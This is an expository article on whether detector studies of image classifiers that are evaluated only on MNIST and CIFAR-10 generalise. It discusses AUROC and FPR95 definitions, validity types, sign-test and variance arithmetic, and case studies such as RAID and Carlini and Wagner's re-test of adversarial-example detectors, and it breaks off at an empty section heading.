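# External validity of deep learning detector studies that use only two datasets, such as MNIST and CIFAR-10

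## What a detector study measures, and what external validity means

In machine learning, a detector is a function that runs beside a neural network and flags inputs for which the network's answer should not be trusted. Image classifiers need this check because they give an answer for every input. A network that sorts handwritten digits will also label a photograph of a frog as a digit, sometimes with high confidence. Researchers usually test a new detector on a few public image datasets, very often just MNIST and CIFAR-10. Many then concede, in a paragraph headed "threats to validity", that the results may not generalise. This limitation concerns external validity, the degree to which a study's finding holds for datasets, models, inputs and settings it did not test.

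### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector consists of a scoring function S(x) and a threshold λ. The scoring function gives each input x a number, which is higher for more suspicious inputs. The detector flags x when S(x) ≥ λ and otherwise lets it through. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) write the rule this way in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detectors.

The simplest score in wide use is the maximum softmax probability. A classifier's last layer produces one raw number per class. The softmax function exponentiates these numbers and divides each exponential by the sum of all of them, so the results are positive and add up to one. People loosely call the largest result the network's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed treating a low maximum as a warning sign. *A Unified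 Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the method as a general-purpose baseline that newer detectors did not easily beat.

*Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) turns max f(x) into a suspicion score by negating it, and flags x when −max f(x) exceeds a threshold. The score 1 − max f(x) ranks the inputs in the same order and is easier to read.

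The method works as long as abnormal inputs tend to get lower confidence values than normal ones, even though the confidence is not an accurate probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier and got a confidence of 91%.

Take an invented case with nine images.

| Images | Suspicion scores (1 − largest softmax probability) |
|---|---|
| Five normal | 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 |
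| Four abnormal | 0.08, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 |

With λ = 0.25, the detector flags three of the four abnormal images, a true positive rate of 75%, and one of the five normal images, a false positive rate of 20%. With λ = 0.08, it flags all four abnormal images but also two of the five normal ones, so the rates rise to 100% and 40%. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at each threshold gives the ROC curve.

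The area under that curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a random abnormal input scores as more suspicious than a random normal one. The four abnormal and five normal images here form twenty pairs. The abnormal image at 0.08 ranks above three normal ones, the one at 0.30 ranks above four, and the other two rank above all five. That is 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 85%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

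If we replace the four abnormal images with others that score 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.30, the AUROC falls to 10 out of 20, exactly chance, and the true positive rate at λ = 0.25 drops to 25%. The false positive rate stays at 20% because the detector and the normal images are unchanged. An AUROC therefore describes a detector together with one set of normal and one set of abnormal inputs, and papers that report it as a property of the detector alone can mislead readers. In real experiments with a single digit classifier, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured AUROCs of 99% against uniform noise, 96% against handwritten characters from other alphabets and 85% against typeface characters.

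The AUROC also does not account for how rare abnormal inputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are abnormal and the detector uses the first threshold above, which flags 75% of abnormal inputs and 20% of normal ones. It raises 75 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones, so its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is under 4%. Some papers therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which depends on the proportion of abnormal inputs.

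Papers also differ on which class they call positive. Zhang and colleagues count abnormal inputs as positive, whereas the survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) counts normal inputs as positive. The choice affects the AUPR but not the AUROC, since reversing both the scores and the labels changes no comparison. Hendrycks and Gimpel, for example, tested CIFAR-10 photographs against pictures of scenes and got an AUPR of 89% with the normal images as positives and 97% with the abnormal ones.

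A popular metric, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95), is worse because the same name covers two quantities. If abnormal is positive, FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags while catching 95% of the abnormal ones. If normal is positive, it is the share of abnormal inputs that the detector accepts while accepting 95% of the normal ones. On the first set of nine images, the two definitions give 40% and 50%. Anyone who compares FPR95 figures across papers has to check first which definition each paper uses. From here on, abnormal inputs are the positives.

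### What counts as abnormal

The normal inputs in a study are test images from the in-distribution (ID) dataset, the one from which the classifier learned. The abnormal ones can be several quite different things:

- A near-OOD input. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a source other than the training distribution, and in most benchmarks they are images of a class the classifier does not know. Near-OOD ones resemble the ID data closely, like a photograph of a bottle from CIFAR-100 shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, which knows animals and vehicles.
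- A far-OOD input, which hardly resembles the ID data at all: a handwritten 7 shown to the same classifier.
- An adversarial example, which somebody has changed slightly and on purpose so that the classifier gets it wrong. A photograph of a ship, altered by less than the eye can see, comes out as "airplane".
- A corrupted input, such as a blurred photograph of a dog.
- An ambiguous input, such as a scrawled digit that could be a 4 or a 9.
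- A misclassified input, an ordinary test photograph of a cat that the classifier happens to label "dog".

Not everyone agrees that all six are abnormal. Zhang and colleagues hold that a blurry dog is still a dog, so flagging it is a mistake. But an engineer whose classifier fails on blurred images might want them flagged. Studies therefore differ in whether they count such a flag as correct or as an error.

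In the usual formal definition of an adversarial example, an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x, keeps its size below some bound ε, and succeeds if the classifier's answer changes. This definition doesn't mention the detector, but Karunanayake and colleagues point out that an attacker can target it too, by following the gradient of the suspicion score instead of the gradient of the classifier's loss. An attack is detector-aware if the attacker knows the detector is there and tries to evade it as well as fool the classifier.

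A detector's success on one item on the list is poor evidence that it will succeed on another. A low maximum softmax probability is a reasonable sign that the classifier is uncertain, so it can help detect ambiguous and misclassified images. But an attack that pushes the classifier strongly towards a wrong class often gives that class a very high probability, so the same score makes the attacked image look normal.

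### MNIST and CIFAR-10

MNIST contains 70,000 images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is greyscale and 28 × 28 pixels, so the classifier receives 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.

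The small datasets are popular largely because training on them takes little compute. ImageNet-1K, the usual large alternative, has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, which networks commonly process at 224 × 224 pixels. One pass through it involves more than a thousand times as many pixels as a pass through CIFAR-10. A detector paper may need dozens of training runs to cover several detectors, several attacks and repeated random starts, and a laboratory with modest computing resources can complete them on the small datasets. For its digit experiments, the 2016 baseline paper used a network of three layers with 256 units each.

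Standard architectures such as ResNet and DenseNet also come with published training recipes for CIFAR-10, so researchers who use them have one fewer choice to justify.

Comparability is probably the most persistent reason for using these datasets. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, earlier work on anomalies in deep classifiers often relied on low-quality or proprietary data, and Hendrycks and Gimpel avoided this by repurposing existing public datasets, with one supplying the normal images and another the abnormal ones. They proposed these as standard tasks, and other researchers adopted them. Once a few dozen papers have reported CIFAR-10 results, an author who leaves CIFAR-10 out can't compare a new method with theirs. Even the first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, which was meant to unify evaluation, ran mostly on MNIST and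 CIFAR.

None of these reasons has anything to do with whether the two datasets represent the images on which people will later use a detector.

### Four kinds of validity

The terms "internal validity" and "external validity" come from research on teaching. Campbell and Stanley's 1963 chapter *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, which built on a 1957 paper by Campbell, divided doubts about an experiment into these two groups. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in this particular experiment, and external validity concerns the populations, settings, treatments and measurements to which the effect extends. Campbell and Stanley regarded internal validity as the bare minimum and external validity as a question that is "never completely answerable". They also warned that the two often conflict, since a design feature that strengthens one may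 weaken the other.

The two kinds of validity later became four, and Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, treat statistical conclusion validity and construct validity alongside the original two. The scheme reached software engineering largely through *Experimentation in Software Engineering* (Wohlin, Runeson and colleagues, 2024), a textbook first published in 2000. ELLIIT's *Quality Assurance in Continuous Software Engineering* (2026) credits the book with more than 12,000 citations and calls it the standard work in the field. ELLIIT is not a neutral source, since it is a Swedish research network that counts one of the book's authors among its members, but the four headings are common in software engineering papers, including those on detectors.

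Suppose a paper reports an AUROC of 95% on CIFAR-10 for its new detector, against 93% for maximum softmax probability. Maximum softmax probability is the baseline, meaning the existing detector (or no detector) with which the paper compares the new one. Each of the four kinds of validity corresponds to a different way of doubting this result.

- Conclusion validity: the gap may be noise. If the authors trained one network once, a second random start might have reversed the two figures.
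- Internal validity: something other than the detector may have produced the gap. Perhaps the authors tuned the new detector on the very OOD images with which they tested it, while the baseline had nothing to tune. Zhang and colleagues list four earlier papers that chose settings on test samples. The remedy is a held-out OOD dataset, which the authors use only for the final test and never for fitting the detector or setting its threshold.
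- Construct validity: the test may not measure what its name promises. Tiny ImageNet, a common source of OOD images for CIFAR-10, contains pictures of things that CIFAR-10 also contains, and Zhang and colleagues had to leave out 1,203 of them. Leave them in, and a detector that correctly accepts a familiar object loses points for missing an unfamiliar one.
- External validity: the gap may be real, due to the detector and properly measured, and still vanish on chest X-rays or street scenes.

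The fourth doubt can remain even when the other three have been answered well. Shadish and colleagues describe Endostatin, a drug that a Boston laboratory reported to shrink tumours. Other respected researchers could not reproduce the effect, even with supplies shipped from Boston, until some of them travelled there and learned how to store and handle the drug and inject it at the right depth and angle. The original finding was sound, but it depended on conditions that the original team did not fully understand and so could not have listed. A detector's lead on CIFAR-10 may likewise depend on the image size or a detail of the training recipe without anyone having noticed.

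Shadish and colleagues argue that the conditions most worth finding are usually those that reverse an effect, rather than those that only change its size. This seems right for detectors. If a new detector's two-point lead shrinks to half a point on another dataset, the paper's advice to use it still stands, but if the lead turns into a deficit, the advice is wrong for that dataset. A caveat like "our results may not generalise" does not distinguish between these outcomes.

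Researchers disagree about how much external validity a single study should have. A survey in empirical software engineering found strong and often opposing opinions on the trade-off between internal and external validity, and Mailach, Siegmund and colleagues returned to the subject ten years later in *Views on Internal and External Validity in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025). Using two small datasets can be defended because they take so little compute that researchers can control everything and repeat every run. This defence only works if they do repeat the runs, since a study with a single training run on each dataset gives up coverage without gaining anything in return.

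### Two meanings of "two datasets"

The phrase "we evaluate on two datasets" has two senses, and papers do not always make clear which one they intend.

In the first sense, the study has two datasets of normal inputs. The authors train one classifier on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, and test the detector on both. The abnormal inputs are additional, but in work on adversarial examples the authors make them from the test images, so they don't increase the number of datasets.

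In the second sense, the study has one dataset of normal inputs and one of abnormal inputs, for instance CIFAR-10 images for the classifier and MNIST digits as the OOD images. This single pair is the minimum needed to score an OOD detector. Although the study uses two datasets, it doesn't compare results across datasets, because neither the normal nor the abnormal side varies. Swapping the roles, so that CIFAR-10 photographs are the OOD images for an MNIST classifier, gives a second pair and a different problem, which needs a different classifier.

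The image experiments in the 2016 baseline paper used three ID datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) but nine pairings of normal with abnormal inputs, including those with synthetic noise. The paper also tested detection on text and speech.

External validity depends on more than the number of datasets. Shadish and colleagues describe every experiment as a combination of units, treatments, observations and settings, and note that most experiments sample each of these narrowly and for convenience. The corresponding list for a detector study has five entries, and a general claim about a detector generalises over all five at once.

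A detector's measured performance depends partly on the in-distribution (ID) dataset, the kind and source of the abnormal inputs, and the model architecture, which often changes with the dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel used a small fully connected network for MNIST and a much deeper wide residual network for CIFAR-10. The softmax score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 97% on MNIST and 93% on CIFAR-10, but the difference could have come from the images, the network or both.

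The fourth entry is the set of competing detectors, because a detector can only be called better in comparison with another. The same paper proposed a second detector, which beat the softmax baseline on some tasks but not others.

The last is the threshold, λ, which is the easiest to forget because the AUROC averages over every possible λ, while a working system must use a single value. In the 2016 experiments, the mean confidence on abnormal inputs was 72% for scene pictures shown to the CIFAR-10 classifier and 92% for typeface characters shown to the MNIST classifier. A rule that flags every input with confidence below 80% would flag a picture at 72% but accept a character at 92%.

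## The step from two datasets to a general claim

Authors who test a detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10 usually want to claim that it works in general, or that it generally works better than other detectors. Most of them know that this goes beyond what they measured. Their validity paragraphs usually admit this and then give a reason to think the gap is small.

### How authors word the threat

In *RAID*, Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz (2020) proposed detecting adversarial examples by measuring how strongly a classifier's neurons respond to an image. They ran normal and attacked images through the classifier and discarded the half of the neurons whose average response differed least between the two. They then picked 64 of the remaining neurons at random and trained a random forest, a vote among 32 decision trees, to tell the two sets of responses apart.

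The RAID study tested its detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with one convolutional network for each. Of the six attacks it used, three limit the change to any single pixel (the L∞ norm), two limit the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images (L2), and one limits the number of pixels changed (L0). The study compared RAID with three detectors from 2019, DSA, LSA and mMutant, and ran every experiment eight times.

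In their validity section, they concede that the results may not generalise to other datasets or network models. They answer that they used "two of the most popular datasets" and borrowed the networks from one of the rival studies. They also describe the attacks as well known and the rival detectors as recent work from top venues. All these replies are about what other researchers use, so they don't help a reader judge whether the detector will work on a different kind of image.

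The eight repetitions are also used to defend the general claim. Each one sampled new neurons and trained a new random forest, but all eight used the same underlying classifier. They therefore measure how much the results vary when the detector is rebuilt, but not when the classifier is retrained.

Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019) had already given a similar defence in *DeepFault*, which presents a method for testing networks rather than flagging inputs. The method looks for neurons that tend to be active when a network errs, then alters images to excite them. Under construct validity, they described MNIST and CIFAR-10 as "widely studied", but popularity is no better an argument for construct validity than for external validity. They were more candid about external validity, writing that they would need more experiments to judge how the method performs in domains and networks unlike those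 they had tried.

Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, used four datasets rather than two (CIFAR-10, house numbers, traffic signs and faces). Their detector, MIST, flags a whole model if an update appears to have planted a trojan, a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret pattern in the image. They tested MIST on eight attacks and compared it with three other detectors, using the same architecture throughout.

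They too write that these choices do not cover every possibility, but they also name conditions under which MIST may do worse, which helps readers decide whether to use it. MIST needs a clean earlier version of the model for comparison, and it becomes less accurate as the model drifts from that version. In their tests, one extra harmless update lowered average accuracy from 95% to 89%, mostly through false alarms.

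### What popularity is good for

Using a popular dataset makes results easier to compare across papers, but the dataset's popularity does not justify generalising from it. However many papers use CIFAR-10, its images may still differ from those on which people will run the detector in ways that affect its performance.

*Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018) describes benchmark datasets as only one sample of a broader problem and warns that researchers easily start treating the sample as the problem itself.

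A dataset can become less informative as it becomes popular. Researchers try new ideas on the popular datasets first and drop the ideas that fail there, so published detectors were already selected for doing well on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Even a hundred papers that use the same two datasets provide evidence about only those two.

### The inference, premise by premise

Written out, the step to a general claim has two premises and a conclusion:

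1. The detector beat its rivals on both datasets.
2. Both datasets resemble the target (the images and network on which someone will use the detector) in whatever the detector relies on.
3. So the detector will beat its rivals on the target.

The first premise seems to be a matter of record. The figures are the lowest and highest AUROCs that Eniser and colleagues found for RAID and competing detectors across all their attacks.

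| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| RAID | 95–100% | 85–100% |
| DSA | 92–100% | 64–100% |
| LSA | 93–100% | 61–100% |
| mMutant | 27–99% | 12–97% |

The RAID paper says in its introduction that RAID "consistently outperforms" the other detectors. In the detailed results, mMutant did better than RAID on both datasets against the Carlini-Wagner attack, one of the strongest of the six attacks. On CIFAR-10, mMutant also did better against two other attacks, though never by more than 4 points. On MNIST, RAID, DSA and LSA had similar results, and LSA beat RAID by 2 points in one test.

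The researchers re-tuned DSA and LSA for each experiment, which gave those two an advantage. But the claim that RAID won on both datasets summarizes many comparisons, some of which it lost.

RAID's strongest claim is about the worst case, where its lowest AUROC is higher than every rival's lowest on both datasets. However, its worst-case lead over the next best detector was about ten times as large on CIFAR-10 (21 points) as on MNIST (2 points). After training on all six attacks, RAID flagged 99% of the attacked images on either dataset, but it also wrongly flagged 16% of the normal images on MNIST and 34% on CIFAR-10.

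The general claim depends mostly on the second premise, which authors seldom state. Checking this premise requires knowing what the detector relies on, which is fairly clear for mMutant. It makes many slightly altered copies of the network and flags an image if the copies often label it differently from the original network. It relies on the labels of attacked images changing easily when the network is slightly altered, which they tend to do when the network gives its wrong answer with low confidence.

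Some attacks, however, produce wrong answers with about 99% confidence. Against one of them, projected gradient descent, mMutant's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 12%, far worse than chance.

Eniser and colleagues built a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that produces only errors made with at least 95% confidence. mMutant had beaten RAID against the ordinary attack but did worse than RAID against this version. They could run this test only on CIFAR-10 because the attack couldn't produce such confident errors on MNIST. A researcher who had run the Carlini-Wagner attack only on MNIST would have seen mMutant at its best and could not have used that attack to expose the failure.

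RAID needs enough neurons that respond differently to attacked images, and their number may depend on the network. The MNIST network had 320 neurons and the CIFAR-10 network had 2,208. When the researchers deliberately had RAID use the least informative neurons, every AUROC on CIFAR-10 dropped to 50%. They attributed this to the larger network having many more uninformative neurons.

RAID normally discards a fixed half of the neurons and picks 64 of the rest at random. In a much larger network, most of the remaining half could still be uninformative, and the 64 picked might include few useful ones. Tests on two small networks can't show whether this happens, and the researchers left larger networks to future work.

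A result on MNIST may also fail to hold on CIFAR-10. DeepFault has three formulas for scoring how suspicious a neuron is, and Eniser and colleagues compared each with choosing neurons at random. Images altered using neurons chosen by one formula, D*, fooled all three MNIST networks significantly more often than images altered using random neurons. Eniser and colleagues found no significant difference on the CIFAR-10 networks.

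In one MNIST setting, the network correctly classified 20% of the images generated using neurons that D* selected, against 59% for randomly selected neurons, so D* was much better at causing errors. In one CIFAR-10 setting, the figures were 90% and 79%, so D* was worse than random selection. The difference may come from the networks rather than the datasets, because the MNIST networks were fully connected and the CIFAR-10 networks were convolutional. Either way, D* relied on something that was present in the MNIST half of the study and absent from the CIFAR-10 half. Sometimes a method relies on a detail that nobody would think to mention, such as the pixels at the border of MNIST images, which hardly ever change.

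The conclusion would follow if both premises held exactly, but the second holds only roughly, so the size of the lead matters. A 21-point lead can remain even when the test images differ considerably from the target, but a new training recipe may be enough to eliminate a lead of 2 points.

### Counting wins

Without a reason to believe the second premise, one can still try to use statistics, treating the two datasets as a sample from all the datasets that matter and asking how much can be inferred about the rest from two wins. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) is the standard treatment, and its reasoning applies equally to detectors. Demšar stresses that the sample size in such a comparison is the number of datasets, which does not increase with more images per dataset or more resampling.

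The simplest method is the sign test, which counts only wins. If two detectors are equally good overall, each has a 1/2 probability of winning on any dataset. The new one then wins on two out of two datasets with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Researchers usually want this probability below 1/20 before they call a result significant.

Demšar's table of critical values starts at five datasets, where a method must win on all five. The probability of doing so by chance is 1/32, or about 3%. The table is labelled "two-tailed", but its values fit a one-sided test. A researcher who would take five wins for the old detector just as seriously should double the probability to about 6%, and so needs six datasets to get below 5%.

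Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which also uses the sizes of the gains. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring which method won, and adds up the ranks of the wins and losses separately. In an example comparing a decision-tree learner with and without tuning on 14 datasets, the ranks added up to 93 for the tuned version's wins and 12 for its losses. The difference is significant because, for 14 datasets, the smaller total only has to be 21 or less.

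This test can't provide strong evidence from only two datasets. Even the best possible result, in which a given method wins on both, would occur one time in four if the methods were equally good, regardless of the margins. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, accepted these basic procedures and extended them to studies that compare every method with every other.

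A prospective user probably wants to know how often the detector could still lose. Suppose it wins on a share w of all datasets. The probability that it wins on all of n randomly drawn datasets is then wⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives w = 0.05^(1/n), the lowest share still reasonably compatible with n wins out of n. The detector could therefore lose on up to 1 − 0.05^(1/n) of all datasets, which is 78% for n = 2.

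| Datasets, all of them wins | Probability if the detectors are equally good | Share of datasets on which the detector could still lose (95% bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 78% |
| 4 | 6% | 53% |
| 5 | 3% | 45% |
| 16 | 0.002% | 17% |

Bringing the last column down to 5% would take 59 wins in a row.

The strength of the evidence depends on whether one counts verdicts or datasets. Pasini and colleagues pooled the verdicts of MIST and its strongest rival, FeatuRE, over all datasets and attacks, roughly 640 verdicts each, and reported a p-value of about 10⁻²⁴. This is strong evidence that MIST does better on those four datasets, although the false-alarm counts on each dataset are the same for every attack, which suggests that the same few clean models were counted eight times. A claim about untested datasets requires counting datasets instead. MIST won on all four, which would happen with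 probability 1/16 if the two detectors were equally good.

Even the 1/16 figure assumes that the datasets were drawn at random. Nobody draws them that way, and there is no list of all image classification problems to draw from. Researchers choose datasets that are free, labelled, small and familiar, which leaves out most medical and industrial images. They often develop a method on the same datasets they later use to report its results, and they may drop a dataset on which it did badly without saying so.

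Demšar's tests also require independent datasets. MNIST and CIFAR-10 may not be independent, since both consist of small images of single objects, and whatever helps a detector on one may well help it on the other.

For these reasons, the 78% bound is, if anything, too optimistic. It can be too pessimistic for someone whose own images closely resemble CIFAR-10, but relying on that resemblance means relying on the second premise, which needs its own evidence.

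### More images, more runs or more datasets

A paper can report very precise figures without reducing this uncertainty. Suppose a detector catches 90% of 10,000 attacked test images. The standard error of that rate, which is the typical error due to the choice of test images, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. It covers only the variation among images from the same source. Testing 100,000 images would shrink it to 0.1 points, but the detector's performance on chest X-rays would be as uncertain as before.

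Demšar imagines one method beating another on each of a thousand datasets, but never by a statistically significant margin on any single one. It would be absurd to attribute a thousand wins in a row to luck. Many small wins on different datasets can support a general claim that one large, highly significant win can't.

Results also vary for reasons other than the test images and the choice of dataset. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) studied five deep learning tasks and found that data sampling, random starting weights and the choice of settings all had a marked effect on results.

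*Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) compared the effects of data splitting and random starts by combining ten ways of splitting a dataset with ten random starts for the model. On bicycle-hire data, test error varied clearly between splits but rather little between starts. Because the splits all came from a single dataset, the comparison does not measure how much test error would change with a different dataset.

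*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) concludes that a claim about a method, rather than about one trained system, needs an interval that reflects variation in the random seeds and training data as well as the test data. RAID's eight repetitions don't meet this standard because none of them retrained the classifier.

Suppose a laboratory can afford ten training runs and wants to estimate the average gain of a new detector over a baseline. Let the true gain vary between datasets with a standard deviation of 4 points, and between training runs on the same dataset with a standard deviation of 1 point. With D datasets and R runs on each, the standard error of the average gain is

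√(4²/D + 1²/(D × R)).

The second term is 0.1 however the laboratory divides its ten runs. The first depends only on D.

| Datasets × runs on each | Standard error | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 2.8 points | ± 36 points |
| 5 × 2 | 1.8 points | ± 5 points |
| 10 × 1 | 1.3 points | ± 3 points |

The first interval is so wide because the laboratory doesn't know the figure of 4 points in advance. With two datasets, it has to estimate the spread between datasets from a single difference. The multiplier for a 95% interval, which comes from Student's t distribution, is 12.7 with two datasets, 2.8 with five and 2.3 with ten. These intervals also assume that gains follow a normal distribution, which Demšar warns is impossible to check with small samples of datasets.

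Extra runs on the same two datasets barely reduce the standard error. It is 2.9 points with one run on each dataset and 2.8 with five, and it would still be 2.8 with a million.

A spread of 4 points may even be small. Pasini and colleagues report that MIST beat FeatuRE by 16 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, 16 on house numbers, 32 on traffic signs and 16 on faces. The standard deviation of these gains is 8 points. If they had used only CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the gain would have looked constant. They would also have missed MIST's lowest accuracy, 86% on faces, compared with 95% or more on the other three datasets.

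The calculation leaves out some drawbacks of using more datasets with fewer runs on each. A new dataset takes more work than another run on an old one because someone has to prepare it, train a reasonably accurate classifier on it and adapt every rival detector to it. With only one run on each dataset, the laboratory also can't tell whether a poor result reflects a real weakness in its detector or just a bad run. Two or three runs on each of several datasets may be a better compromise for a laboratory that wants to know where its detector fails.

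People use a detector on particular datasets, so they need to know more than its average gain. If the average gain is 3 points and the standard deviation between datasets is 4 points, then under a normal distribution the new detector does worse than the old one on about 23% of datasets. Someone with a particular dataset in mind has to find out whether it is one of them, and a more precise estimate of the average doesn't help with this.

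### When one or two datasets are enough

These objections count against claims that a detector is better in general. Some useful claims say only that something can happen, and one dataset is enough to show that. For example, if nobody had known whether neuron responses contain enough information to separate attacked images from normal ones, a success on MNIST alone would have shown that they sometimes do.

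A single dataset can also refute a general claim. The CIFAR-10 results for D* show that it does not always beat a random choice of neurons, and more successes on digits would not change that. For the same reason, a study that breaks a detector needs fewer datasets than a study that recommends one.

Knowing how a detector works can also support a broader conclusion than testing it on any feasible sample of datasets. For example, Eniser and colleagues had a reason to expect mMutant to miss attacks that cause confident errors, and that reason isn't specific to CIFAR-10. They tested this expectation by raising the confidence of the errors, and the detector failed. I would trust that result to hold on traffic signs more than I would trust RAID's advantage to, even if RAID also won on a third or fourth dataset.

 

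The explanation has to be specific, however. The argument for RAID starts from the fact that an attacked image gets a different label, so some neurons must respond differently. This is true of every classifier, but it is equally true of ordinary photographs of a cat and a dog. It doesn't show that attacked images differ from normal ones in a consistent way that a random forest can learn, and only the experiments support that claim.

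Simple datasets also make it easier to tell causes of failure apart, which is why researchers who study ambiguous inputs have deliberately chosen them. A person can easily see that a scrawled digit is ambiguous, whereas a failure on a street scene could come from blur, an unfamiliar object, an ambiguous object, or all three. An experiment on digits can establish which of these a detector responds to, but not how often each occurs in street scenes.

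Eniser and colleagues also point out that they published their code so that others could make more extensive comparisons. This is a fair defence of a single study, since no laboratory can cover everything. But it holds only if others use different datasets, and the habit of defending a dataset by its popularity gives them a reason to reuse the same ones.

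## Features of MNIST and CIFAR-10 that change a detector's result

A detector sometimes relies on a quirk of its test images. The clearest cases come from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), which re-examined ten adversarial-example detectors from seven papers. Several of those papers had made claims about only one dataset.

### Ten detectors on both datasets

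Carlini and Wagner attacked a convolutional network on MNIST (99.4% accurate) and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 (91.5% accurate). They considered three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know there is a detector and looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier choose a particular wrong class. The second knows everything about the detector and designs the attack to evade it. The third knows how the defender trained the detector but has to develop the attack on a copy.

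The fully informed attacker could evade all ten detectors. The dataset matters most with the unaware attacker. Results for six of the ten detectors against that attacker are below.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components of the pixels | Detects the attacks | No detectable difference |
| Kernel density | Detects the attacks | Attacked image looks more typical than its original 80% of the time |
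| Classifier retrained with an "attacked" class | 98.5% caught | 70% caught, with 40% false positives |
| Separate network trained to spot attacks | 98% caught | 70% caught, with 40% false positives |
| Principal components of hidden layers | 62% caught, with 37% false positives | 56% caught, with 40% false positives |
| Dropout | 75% caught | 95% caught |

Only the hidden-layer detector did about equally badly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The paper that introduced it had reported 80% detection on ImageNet without false positives, but against a weaker attack.

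### The black border of MNIST

Hendrycks and Gimpel, who also proposed the softmax baseline, devised the first detector in the table. It uses principal component analysis, which describes each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns called components. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so there are 784 components. The training images vary most along the first component, and each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

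Hendrycks and Gimpel had noticed that attacked digits put unusually large weights on the last components. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this and then worked out why:

1. An MNIST digit sits in the middle of its frame, so the pixels along the border are zero in almost every image.
2. A pixel that never changes adds no variance, so the analysis leaves it until last. The last 74 components consist mostly of border pixels and together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images.
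3. A normal digit therefore has a weight of practically zero on each of these components.
4. An attack alters whatever pixels help to fool the classifier, including some on the border. Those pixels become slightly positive, and the weights on the last components are no longer zero.

On MNIST, a rule that flags any digit whose border isn't black would probably catch many of the same attacks as a detector that checks the last principal components. CIFAR-10 photographs fill the whole frame, so they have no black border and the detector loses this signal. Even on MNIST, an attacker can evade the detector by not changing those components.

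The same quirk supported a second defence. If attacks needed the last components, a classifier given only the first few should be hard to fool. Bhagoji and colleagues built one that used 25 components, and fooling it took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the same network with all 784. But that network was fully connected. Carlini and Wagner found that an undefended convolutional network was more accurate and harder to fool, and that removing components from a convolutional network's input didn't help.

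### Detectors that work on only one of the two

The kernel-density detector looks at the last hidden layer of the classifier. Let h(x) be that layer's output for image x, and let X be the set of n training images in the class that the classifier chose. The density is

(1/n) Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²), summed over the images s in X.

The detector flags an image x when the density at x is low. Each training image near x adds almost 1 to the density and each distant one adds almost 0, with σ setting how close counts as near. On CIFAR-10, the attack usually raised the density. Flagging high densities instead might help on CIFAR-10, but the detector would then fail on MNIST.

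The two trained detectors learned from examples of attacked images. One added an eleventh class for such images to the classifier, and the other was a separate binary classifier. The papers that introduced them made no claims about CIFAR-10. The detectors caught 70% of attacked images at a 40% false positive rate, which is better than the 40% that random flagging would catch at that rate, but not good enough to be useful.

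MNIST was the easier dataset in these three cases, but the dropout detector caught a larger share of attacks on CIFAR-10 (95%) than on MNIST (75%). This detector runs the classifier about 30 times, switching off a different random set of neurons each time, and flags the image if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner give no false positive rate for the CIFAR-10 figure, so part of the difference may come from the detector's threshold.

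The dropout detector forced an informed attacker to distort images more on both datasets, but which dataset it protected better depends on the measure. On MNIST, the average distortion needed rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which people can begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, it rose proportionally more, about fivefold, but only to 1.1, which is still invisible.

Carlini and Wagner advised researchers to test on more than MNIST. On CIFAR-10, detectors that their inventors had tested only on MNIST typically could not support an accurate classifier, missed even simple attacks, or were weaker than the other detectors. Testing on both datasets follows this advice and would have revealed the weaknesses of the first four detectors in the table. But Carlini and Wagner called CIFAR-10 reasonable only for the time being, and expected that better defences might need harder datasets such as ImageNet.

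As in the DeepFault study, both the network and the dataset changed, so the change of network could explain some of these differences, but not the border-pixel result.

### When unfamiliar images look more probable

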